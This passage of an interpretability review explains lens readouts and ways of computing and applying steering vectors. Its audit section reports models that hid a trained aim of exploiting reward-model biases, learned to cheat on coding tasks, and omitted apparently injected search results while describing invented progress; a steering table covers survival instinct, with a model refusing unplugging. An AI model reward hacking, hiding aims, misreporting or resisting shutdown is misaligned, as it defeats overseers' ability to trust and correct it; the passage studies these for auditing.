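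The growing gap is weaker evidence for suppression than it seems. Suppose an early readout gives every digit a probability of 0.001, and the model finally gives 0.5 to the wrong digit and 0.2 to the right one. The gap between them has grown from 0 to 0.3, but the right answer has become 200 times as likely. The test also included only cases where the model answered wrongly, so the gap had to be positive at the end. A fall in the right answer's own score would be better evidence.

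The probe results are also inconclusive. Datta and colleagues trained a separate set of probes for each letter, so a probe may be calculating the count from spelling information that the model never used to count. One attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B provides some causal support. Copying its output from a run on the original prompt into a run on an altered one made the original answer less likely, although this should have helped to restore it. The study shows convincingly that these models have information about letters that they fail to use, but it is less clear that they ever work out the answer and then discard it.

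### Contrasting layers to improve answers

If later layers add factual knowledge, a program might get better answers by favouring the words that gain most between an earlier layer and the last. This is the idea behind DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023. Asked for the capital of Washington State, a model may find "Seattle" plausible from early on, while "Olympia" becomes likely only in the later layers. DoLa scores each word by

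$$s(x) = \log p_L(x) - \log p_\ell(x),$$

where $p_L$ is the model's final distribution and $p_\ell$ is the logit lens readout at an earlier layer. At every step it picks, from a set of candidate layers, the one whose readout differs most from the final distribution. It considers only words with at least a tenth of the top word's final probability, since otherwise a very unlikely word could win by rising from almost nothing to slightly more.

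This filter does not always help. In the toy model that names the colour of Mars, the probability of "red" rises by a factor of 1.9, from 0.33 at the middle layer to 0.63 at the end. The probability of "the" more than doubles, from 0.05 to 0.11, and it passes the filter because 0.11 is more than a tenth of 0.63. DoLa would therefore choose "the" instead of the correct answer.

Chuang and colleagues reported gains of 12 to 17 percentage points for the original LLaMA models on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Current models may not gain as much. The method subtracts an earlier layer's readout from the final prediction, so it needs that readout to be a less informed version of the prediction. Wei and colleagues' measurements of early exit suggest that newer models meet this condition less well, because their intermediate outputs stay unlike the final one until near the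 last layer. Subtracting them may mostly add noise.

DoLa could also make letter-counting errors worse. If the last layers push a model towards the habitual answer "1", then "1" gains most between the layers DoLa compares, and DoLa would favour it even more strongly. The method can help only where the later layers improve the answer, so it needs testing on each model and task.

### Computation that leaves no words

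Models also use information that does not show up in a lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it breaks its own lines at about the right place, so it must keep track of their length. Yet Gurnee and colleagues found almost no numbers in the J-lens during this task. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the J-lens and the model answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks, and the same pattern held across eleven passages.

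Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models perform well-practised tasks without using the representations that the J-lens reads, but rely on them for explicit answers and unfamiliar combinations of steps. The researchers cannot yet predict which tasks will depend on these representations.

Chain-of-thought models write out their reasoning before answering, while latent chain-of-thought models reason by feeding a series of vectors back into themselves. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies a latent method called CODI. It trains a model to produce a few of these vectors so that its internal state just before the answer matches that of a version that writes out its steps.

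The main model was a small three-layer transformer. Its task was to start with one number and repeatedly multiply by the next number and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. Given 7, 6 and 4, for example, it must compute 7 × 6 + 1 = 43, then 43 × 4 + 1 = 173, and answer 23. The logit lens could decode the middle value, here 43, at all six latent positions, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71.

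To find out where this value mattered, Liang and Pan changed the second number in the prompt, which made the answer wrong, and then restored individual hidden states from the original run. Restoring the second layer's output at the position just before the first latent vector recovered the right answer every time. Restoring the first latent position recovered it about 80 per cent of the time, and restoring the second did so about 70 per cent of the time in the earlier layers. Restoring later positions had no effect, although the middle value was still readable there. The model copied the last number in the prompt straight to the answer position and combined it there with the middle value.

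In three-step problems, both intermediate values were readable, but in problems with four or more steps, usually only the last one or two were. One reason is that the model often doesn't need the earlier values. For example, multiplying 3 or 8 by 10 leaves the same remainder, 30, after division by 50, so the later steps don't depend on which value came before. When a prime number replaces 50, multiplying by anything except zero keeps different values different, so the result depends on every earlier value. In those cases, accuracy fell and the intermediate values became hard or impossible to read. The missing steps in the longer problems are therefore better explained by a shortcut or a failure to reason than by a complete chain of reasoning that the lens couldn't decode.

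Looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, can keep their steps readable for longer. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small looped transformers to follow chains of relations between entities, with at most 11 steps. On 14-step chains, the logit lens still decoded the correct entity at the answer position after every loop in one design. In another design, the entities appeared one after another along the prompt. When the researchers replaced the fifth entity with one from a different chain, the final answer followed the replacement in 73 per cent of cases.

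These conditions suit a lens because every possible intermediate value is a token in the model's vocabulary. Even so, Liang and colleagues found that on some tasks the models answered longer problems correctly without consistently representing the intermediate steps. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model followed the expected steps, even when it has enough loops to carry them out.

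### What the J-lens found in audits

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, an automated tester invited the model to search for anything it was curious about. The model looked up recent interpretability research, and the tester returned fake search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. The model ignored these results and described made-up research progress instead. It is hard to tell why from the output alone.

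Within the text of the invented results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". Gurnee and colleagues infer that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it reads. When the user asked whether it had seen the results, the lens showed "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure". The researchers did no swap or ablation in this case, so the readout supports the claim that the model was suspicious but doesn't show that suspicion caused the omission.

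The reviewer was very impressed by this example because they had not thought of a prompt injection when they first read the transcript. This is why they value the J-lens mainly as a source of hypotheses. A suggestion can be useful even if many others are wrong, because the investigator will test it. Confirming a hypothesis requires knowing how often the same words appear when it is false, and the reviewer wants much more data on that. The J-lens also averages over many contexts and can name only single tokens, so it can be expected to produce false alarms and miss concepts.

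Another test used a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly favored it, and it hid this aim from users. The J-lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens at the start of the model's answers, even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". The J-lens found neither word in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens found neither in the trained model.

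The reviewer counts this as a real success because many researchers had worked hard to find the hidden aim. But narrow training may make a model represent its training material all the time, which would make such aims unusually easy to find. Gurnee and colleagues' results for a different model fit this concern. MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained that model first on documents about cheating on coding tasks and then on the tasks themselves, where it learned to cheat. When the model was given an ordinary request for a credit-card number checker, the J-lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". These words were already common after training on the documents alone, so they may reflect the documents as much as what the model was going to do.

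Gurnee and colleagues also gave the J-lens to an automated investigator, which judged 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. It did about as well as an investigator with natural language autoencoders on four transcripts and worse on two, although the expected answers came from the autoencoder study. In one of those two, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's output indicated that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker from the beginning. The J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian before the word "vodka", so the investigator rejected the claim and lost points. The J-lens may have missed the model's guess, or the autoencoder's description may have been wrong.

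## Computing a steering vector

Many of the experiments above changed a hidden state to test a readout. Activation steering makes the same kind of change to control the output, by adding a vector to the hidden state. Every method of computing this vector produces $d$ numbers that software can add in the same way. A method may start from two prompts, several hundred contrasting answers, a short description of a trait, or only the model's weights.

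### Subtracting one prompt from another

Activation Addition, the method behind the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, needs two short prompts and no training. The software pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens. It runs the model on each, saves the hidden states entering one layer, and subtracts one set from the other to get one vector per token position. It then multiplies these vectors by a steering strength, typically below 15, and adds them to the hidden states of a new prompt, starting at a chosen token. The model then continues the text as usual.

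Turner and colleagues tested a steering vector in GPT-2-XL, made by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings". When they added it at the best layer, more than 90 per cent of completions contained words about weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without steering. The vector also made the model better at predicting real sentences about weddings, and hardly affected its predictions on other sentences. The tokens whose probability rose most were mainly about weddings, so the vector seems to represent the topic rather than just disturb the model.

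Other results were weaker. Steering with single-word vectors for a range of topics made completions on topic 5 to 20 per cent more often, but failed for "art". On prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, steering reduced the average toxicity of OPT from 0.134 to 0.112, but also made the text less fluent, raising a disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8. Both changes were small in LLaMA-3.

Two prompts always differ in more than the intended property. "Love" and "Hate" also differ in spelling, frequency and the words they often appear with, and the vector includes all these differences. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) criticises the method because it works on only some behaviours and depends on the prompt.

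### Averaging over many examples

With more examples, one can average out some of these accidents. Let $P$ be a set of examples with the property and $N$ a set without it. The difference in means is

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_\ell(x).$$

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, the first for the reply's politeness and the second for its length. Two polite replies have states (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two blunt replies have states (1, 1) and (3, 1). The polite mean is (4, 2) and the blunt mean is (2, 1), so subtracting the blunt mean from the polite mean gives the steering vector (2, 1).

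The 2 is the difference in politeness that the researcher wants, but the 1 arises only because one of the polite replies was longer. Adding this vector may therefore make replies longer as well as more polite, and the researcher can't tell this from the calculation.

Pairing the examples does not by itself change the result. The two differences are (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0) and (5, 3) − (3, 1) = (2, 2), and their average is still (2, 1). Pairing helps if it leads the researcher to match the replies in each pair in everything except politeness. If the researcher rewrites the second blunt reply to be as long as the polite one, the blunt reply's state becomes (3, 3). Both differences are then (2, 0), so the steering vector is also (2, 0).

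The difference for pair $i$ has three parts:

$$h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-) = p + s + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $p$ is the difference due to the wanted property, $s$ is any other difference that the pairs share, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the difference specific to pair $i$. If the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and average to zero, their typical contribution to the vector shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so averaging 100 pairs leaves a tenth of the noise of a single pair. Averaging more pairs does not shrink $s$. For example, if every polite reply is longer than its blunt partner, the vector will include length as well as politeness, even with a thousand pairs.

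### Contrastive Activation Addition

Panickssery and colleagues matched their examples with a multiple-choice format. One of their questions asks whether the model consents to being changed to use more slang, with "Yes" as option A and "No" as option B. They append "A" to one copy and "B" to the other, run the model on both, and save the hidden states at the letter. The vector is the average difference over all the questions in the dataset $D$:

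$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in D}\big[h_\ell(x, y^+) - h_\ell(x, y^-)\big],$$

where $y^+$ is the letter that matches the behaviour and $y^-$ is the other letter. The question is identical in both copies, so its topic, length and wording largely cancel.

The letter itself is an unwanted difference. If "A" matches the behaviour in a fraction $q$ of the questions, the letters contribute

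$$(2q - 1)(l_A - l_B)$$

to the vector, where $l_A - l_B$ is the average difference due to the letters alone. This is zero when each letter is right half the time. At $q = 0.6$, a fifth of the difference remains.

Panickssery and colleagues checked their data by plotting the states along their two main directions of variation. The states always separated by letter. With a useful dataset, they should also separate by behaviour. The separation by behaviour began about a third of the way through the layers, and for refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat it appeared suddenly at layer 10. They also let the model continue after the letter to see whether the letter stood for the behaviour. In one question, a Sikh user asked which of two views the model shared. The model wrote that it completely agreed "as a Sikh" after the letter for the user's view, and defended the existence of other spiritual paths after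 the other letter.

Most of the questions came from Anthropic's human-written set, and GPT-4 wrote the ones on hallucination and refusal. Computing each vector took less than five minutes on one processor because it requires no backward passes. The researchers then rescaled the vectors to a common length and added them at every position after the user's prompt.

The table shows results for Llama 2 13B Chat. The behaviour columns give the average probability of the matching answer on 50 new questions, with the vector subtracted, absent or added. The last two columns give the average probability of the correct answer on the MMLU knowledge test. Without steering, this probability was 0.63.

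| Behaviour | Pairs | Subtracted | No vector | Added | MMLU, subtracted | MMLU, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 360 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Corrigibility | 290 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Myopic reward | 950 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
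| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Refusal | 408 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Corrigibility here means accepting correction, and myopic reward means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For six of the seven vectors, adding the vector increased the behavior and subtracting it reduced the behavior. Adding the seventh, the sycophancy vector, slightly reduced sycophantic answers, even though it was computed from one of the largest datasets.

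The name "survival instinct" is misleading because the scoring instructions assign high scores to answers that accept shutdown. In the published example, the model agrees to be unplugged when the researchers add the vector and refuses when they subtract it. Anyone who reuses a published vector should try both signs first.

At worst, steering removed almost half of the model's margin over guessing on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Panickssery and colleagues had cut each question to two options, so guessing would score about 0.50, and the lowest score with steering was 0.57. The effect looks small in raw scores, and they describe it as not significant. Subtracting vectors lowered the score by 0.03 on average, while adding them left the average unchanged.

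A vector computed from answer letters may also affect free text differently from multiple-choice answers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, adding the refusal vector raised the probability of the refusing answer from 0.74 to 0.89, but GPT-4's refusal ratings of open-ended answers stayed at 4.62 out of 10. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score from 0.69 to 0.62 but raised the open-ended rating from 0.58 to 1.26.

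### Choosing the tokens and the text

Because a multiple-choice answer is a single token, it is clear which hidden state to use, but for ordinary text the researcher has to choose. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan report in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) that concepts which seem impossible to steer can become completely steerable after subtle changes in how the vector is extracted. One of their remedies uses the model's attention to select the relevant tokens automatically. So if a vector fails, the model may still have a direction for the concept.

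A recent case suggests that a steering vector may be better computed from text that the model did not produce, even though the model will be steered on its own text. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics by editing its weights, without any training. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit was a form of activation steering. It pushes the hidden states along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current state.

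The small model's main fault was getting stuck in loops. Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, and computed the direction from them. Wang and colleagues found that this direction worked substantially better than one computed from Qwen's real answers. One likely reason is that the texts in each pair differ in little except repetition, whereas real answers that loop are also longer than those that don't and probably come from harder problems.

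### Directions in attention heads

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, each with its own weights and its own small output vector. Inference-Time Intervention, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, steers the outputs of selected heads to make a model more truthful. It needs questions with answers labelled true or false:

1. Run the model on each question and answer, and save the output of every head at the last token. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, with 128 numbers each.
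2. For each head, train a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones, and keep the heads whose probes do best on held-out examples.
3. For each of these heads, compute the direction $\theta$ from the mean output on false answers to the mean on true ones, scaled to length 1.
4. While the model writes its answer, add $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the head's output at every position, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outputs along $\theta$.

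Scaling by $\sigma$ shifts each head's output in proportion to how much it normally varies. A fixed matrix then maps that output into the residual stream, so the procedure is equivalent to adding one constant vector to the stream in each affected layer. Li and colleagues raised the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. But the directions came from questions in the same benchmark, so the result is weaker evidence about truthfulness on other subjects.

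A probe's weights are also a direction, and one could steer with them directly. For data with the same covariance $\Sigma$ in both groups, the standard linear probe has the weights

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-),$$

which is the difference in means corrected for how the states vary within each group. In the example with polite and blunt replies, the pooled covariance and the resulting weights are

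$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The probe ignores length, because length gives no further help in telling the groups apart once politeness is known.

The correction can also make steering worse, because it gives large weights to directions along which the states hardly vary. This is why Emneby and colleagues' unpenalised probes for birth years predicted well but steered badly. Li and colleagues found that the difference in means steered better than the probe weights, so they used the probes only to select heads.

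### Starting from a description of a trait

Writing hundreds of matched questions for every new trait takes work. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated this in *Persona Vectors*, with a procedure that needs only the trait's name and a short description:

1. A language model reads the description and writes five pairs of opposing system prompts, 40 questions that might bring out the trait, and a scoring guide. For the trait "evil", one prompt in each pair encourages malice and the other forbids it.
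2. The model to be steered answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The other half is for testing.
3. A judge model scores each answer for the trait. The software drops answers that do not match their prompt, such as a kind answer to a prompt that asked for malice.
4. The software averages the hidden states over all the tokens of each remaining answer. The persona vector at each layer is the mean for answers with the trait minus the mean for answers without it.

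Chen and colleagues computed vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and adding each vector increased the corresponding trait. When further training moved a model's hidden states along one of these vectors, the model also tended to show more of that trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

Averaging over a whole answer suits traits that show in a reply's overall manner rather than in any one word. Anthropic researchers later cited persona vectors as a reason for training sparse autoencoders on states averaged over a whole conversational turn, and found that the resulting features captured more of a transcript's high-level character.

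The answers in step 4 are much less closely matched than the answer letters used by Panickssery and colleagues. They respond to the same question but may differ in length, tone and subject. All the positive answers also follow an instruction to show the trait, so the vector may contain something like "playing a part on request" as well as the trait itself. More answers would not remove this, because it belongs to the shared part $s$. The correlations with training reduce this concern, because those tests used no system prompt with instructions to behave badly.

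### Training the vector

The methods so far compute a vector from hidden states, with no guarantee that adding it will change the output as desired. One can instead search directly for a vector that has the desired effect. The software adds a trial vector at one layer, measures how likely the model is to write the desired text, and uses backpropagation to adjust the vector so that this text becomes more likely. The model's weights stay fixed, so in Llama-2-7B only the vector's 4,096 numbers change.

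The simplest objective makes the desired response $y^+$ likely after the prompt $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y^+ \mid x;\, h_\ell + v)\big].$$

Subramani and colleagues (2022) optimised each vector to make the model produce one particular sentence, and the model reproduced it almost perfectly. A vector for a general behaviour needs many prompts and responses. Optimising it to make those responses more likely rewards anything that raises their likelihood, including matching their length, style and vocabulary, even if the undesired responses share these features.

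Cao and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with Bi-directional Preference Optimization, or BiPO. They wanted to improve on vectors computed from answer letters, because a model does not always go on to behave as the letter implies. Their training data pair each prompt with a response that shows the behaviour, $y^+$, and one that shows its opposite, $y^-$. For any added vector $u$, let

$$r_u(y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x;\, h_\ell + u)}{p(y \mid x;\, h_\ell)}$$

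be the change in the response's log-probability. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(d\beta\,[\,r_{dv}(y^+) - r_{dv}(y^-)\,]\big)\Big],$$

where $d$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $\beta$ is a fixed positive number, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When $d = +1$, the software adds the vector, and the loss falls if $y^+$ gains more than $y^-$. When $d = -1$, it subtracts the vector, and the loss falls if $y^-$ gains more. Features common to both responses raise both terms and cancel.

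For example, suppose $\beta = 1$ and adding $v$ doubles the probability of $y^+$ and halves that of $y^-$. The difference between the two changes in log-probability is $\log 4$, whose sigmoid is 0.8, so the loss is 0.22. The loss would be 0.69 if the vector had no effect or if it doubled the probability of both responses. Doubling both would count as an improvement under the simpler objective.

On open-ended questions about traits such as the desire for power or wealth, Cao and colleagues' vectors changed Llama-2-7B-chat's answers over a wider range than vectors from Contrastive Activation Addition did. The vectors also worked on Vicuna, another chat model based on Llama 2.

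A year later, a stronger objective came from a group that had already compared many methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had built AxBench, a benchmark for steering and concept detection on Gemma models, where plain prompting steered better than every other method. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues tried to close the gap with Reference-free Preference Steering, or RePS. It has one term for promoting a concept and one for suppressing it:

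$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^+|}\log p(y^+ \mid x;\, h_\ell + \alpha v) - \frac{1}{|y^-|}\log p(y^- \mid x;\, h_\ell + \alpha v),$$

$$\Delta^- = \frac{\beta^-}{|y^-|}\log p(y^- \mid x;\, \tilde h_\ell) - \frac{1}{|y^+|}\log p(y^+ \mid x;\, \tilde h_\ell),$$

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(\Delta^+) + \log \mathrm{sigmoid}(\Delta^-)\big].$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\tilde h_\ell$ is the hidden state with any positive component along $v$ removed. The weights $\beta^+$ and $\beta^-$ are at least 1 and grow when the unsteered model assigns a much higher probability to the other response.

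RePS differs from BiPO in three ways that matter in practice. First, it suppresses a concept by removing the direction, whereas BiPO subtracts the vector, which pushes the model towards an opposite that may not exist. Agreeing with the user has an opposite, for example, but the Golden Gate Bridge has no obvious one. Second, RePS divides by length, which keeps long responses from dominating the loss. Third, the original model's probabilities enter the comparison only through the weights. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS steered better than vectors trained with the simpler objective and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting.

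In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) concludes from this work and his own that trained vectors steer better than differences in means while preserving the quality of the text. Training them takes more compute, since every step needs a forward and a backward pass, and it requires whole responses. It can also exploit any quirk of the model that lowers the loss. Hewitt trained a single direction that produces four unrelated behaviours at four different strengths, so a trained vector needs testing at the exact strength that will be used.

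### Using directions from a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder supplies a large stock of vectors at once. It is a small network trained to rebuild hidden states from a dictionary of directions, using only a few of them for each state:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(h) \geq 0,$$

where most of the amounts $f_i(h)$ are zero. Each $d_i$ is a feature direction and can serve as a steering vector. To find a suitable one, a researcher looks at the passages on which each feature is most active. The dictionary needs a great deal of text and computation to train, but after that a new vector costs only a search.

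In the best-known example, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

A behaviour may need several features together. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes a greedy search that expresses an existing steering vector as a combination of a few dictionary directions. In Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, the search found several abstract features related to refusal, and combinations of them could steer the model. Breaking up a vector can also expose unwanted features. For example, if a refusal vector contained a feature for long sentences, one could remove that feature.

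The passages that activate a feature show when the model uses it, but not what effect adding it will have. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether adding it will steer behaviour.

### Neurons as ready-made vectors

A model also contains vectors that nobody has to train. Each number in an MLP's expanded middle layer is the activation of one neuron, and the MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

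$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_n a_n(h)\,w_n.$$

Here $a_n(h)$ is the activation of neuron $n$, and $w_n$ is its output vector, a column of the down-projection matrix. When the neuron is active, the model adds a multiple of $w_n$ to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector whose strength depends on the context.

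Shone and Dunlap steer with the output vectors of individual neurons and report that this works about as well as trained methods. They choose the neurons using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate the neurons most, automatic descriptions of the neurons, and the words that the J-lens shows for their output vectors. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search makes the choice.

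This is surprising because an old objection to neurons is that a single one often responds to several unrelated things. The companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examines what neurons add to the stream instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to use at a layer other than its own.

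One of their examples shows why a neuron's description is not enough. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of its activations doesn't mention John. The neuron's activation is also negative on these prompts, so it promotes "John" by adding a negative multiple of its output vector $w_n$. Steering towards "John" therefore requires subtracting $w_n$ rather than adding it.

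Neuron descriptions are improving. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had research agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Such a test makes it easier to trust a search by description, but learning what the neuron's output does still requires a J-lens readout or a trial run.

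A strong enough push on a single neuron can have large effects. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an informal project, pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. The added vectors were 0.5 to 1.25 times as long as a typical hidden state at that layer, and the project kept the strongest push that still gave a coherent reply. Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (3.9 per cent) identified the model as someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted the replies, and no person has checked its labels. When 580 clear cases were rerun, 536 gave the same result.

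A more precise change usually requires steering several neurons together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces how a model goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons handled single steps, such as finding the state, and steering them changed the answer. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

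### Vectors from the model's slopes

The J-lens was designed for reading, but each of its vectors is also a steering vector. Adding a small $\alpha v$ at layer $\ell$ changes the final hidden state by about $\alpha J_\ell v$ on average. If $u_w$ is the row of $W_U$ for the word $w$, written as a column, the word's score before normalisation changes by

$$\alpha\,u_w^\top J_\ell v = \alpha\,\big(J_\ell^\top u_w\big)^\top v.$$

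For a vector of fixed length, this is greatest when $v$ points along $J_\ell^\top u_w$, the J-lens vector for $w$. A fitted lens therefore provides a vector for every word in the vocabulary, with no examples needed. The coordinate swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used these vectors to change the model's answers.

Slopes can also supply vectors without even a word to aim for. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, use the Jacobian $J$ from one layer to a later one and look for the direction that has the largest effect there:

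$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1}\,\lVert Jv\rVert.$$

This is the first right singular vector of $J$, and the next few are the directions at right angles to it with the strongest effects. An iterative method finds them in about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. MELBO, an earlier method, uses training to find directions with large effects on a later layer, so it is not limited to small changes. Both methods find directions to which the model is sensitive, but a researcher must then steer with each direction to learn which behaviour it changes, if any. The methods are therefore more useful for discovering unexpected behaviours than for producing a chosen one.

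In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) informally tested whether a few concept words are enough for steering, using a published lens for Qwen3-1.7B on a laptop. For comparison, he had a vector for writing in capital letters that someone had obtained by first training a version of the model to answer in capitals. The word-based vectors worked well for simple behaviours, such as writing in capitals or speaking strangely. For complex behaviours that a few words cannot clearly express, they were brittle and tended to make the model hallucinate.

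This is probably because the J-lens formula gives a vector that makes the model more likely to say a word, which is often different from doing what the word names. The vector for "refuse", for example, could make the model comply with a request but write about people who refuse things. Matched examples of refusing and complying specify a behaviour like refusal much better than any list of words.

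## Choosing where, how and how strongly to apply the vector

Steering replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v$. Once researchers have the vector $v$, they must choose the layer $\ell$, the token positions and the strength $\alpha$. The best choice for each depends on the others, and a vector that fails at one setting may work at another.

### Layer

Turner and colleagues tried their wedding vector at different layers of GPT-2-XL. It already worked at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 of 48, and was less effective at later layers. Panickssery and colleagues found that the best layers came later for the behaviours they studied in Llama 2 Chat. The best were layer 13 of 32 and its neighbours in the 7B model, and usually layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model.

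A vector added near the end has few layers left to act on it, so it mostly raises the scores of particular words. Early layers, however, may not yet represent the concept along the vector's direction. In the 7B model, for example, refusing and complying answers did not separate until layer 10. A topic such as weddings can be steered early, perhaps because it is closely tied to individual words.

Testing every layer takes time. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a shortcut from Cyberey and colleagues, who choose the layer partly by how cleanly a linear boundary separates the two groups of hidden states. This is a good way to shortlist layers, but they still need a steering test because the model may not use the information that separates the groups.

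Researchers can also steer at every layer, as Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) do in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*. Those who do usually use one strength for all layers, because the number of possible combinations of strengths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Five possible strengths at each of 32 layers would give $5^{32}$ combinations to test.

### Token positions

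Published methods differ in where they add the vector. Turner and colleagues add it at the start of the prompt, and Panickssery and colleagues at every position after the prompt. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds it only at the prompt's last token, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Hsu and colleagues add it at every token.

A vector added to one prompt token can affect the whole answer, because attention carries information from that position to later tokens. If the software also steers each generated token, that token receives the vector both directly and through attention to earlier steered tokens. A strength that works at one position may therefore be far too high when applied at all of them. But steering only the generated tokens may come too late if the model determines its answer while processing the prompt.

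### Strength

In the toy model, the middle state (2, 1) decodes to "Mars" with a probability of 0.62. Adding 3 times the "red" direction, (0, 1), gives (2, 4), which decodes to "red" at 0.59. Much larger strengths add little:

| Strength | State | Mars | red | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 3 | (2, 4) | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 10 | (2, 11) | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 100 | (2, 101) | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

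The probability of "red" cannot exceed 0.67 at any strength, because normalisation rescales every state to the same length. At the limit, the vector takes up all of that length, so the normalised state is (0, 1.414) and the logits are 0, 1.414 and 0. The rest of the state then has almost no effect on the output. "Mars" starts out more than twelve times as likely as "the", but at strength 100 the two are almost equally likely.

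This helps to explain why strong steering produces repetitive text. Each later layer also normalises its input, so it receives nearly the same vector at every steered position, regardless of the text, and the model makes nearly the same prediction each time. If the toy model always picked its most likely word, it would write "red red red". Panickssery and colleagues found that large steering strengths made Llama 2's open-ended answers worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so they limited the strengths they used.

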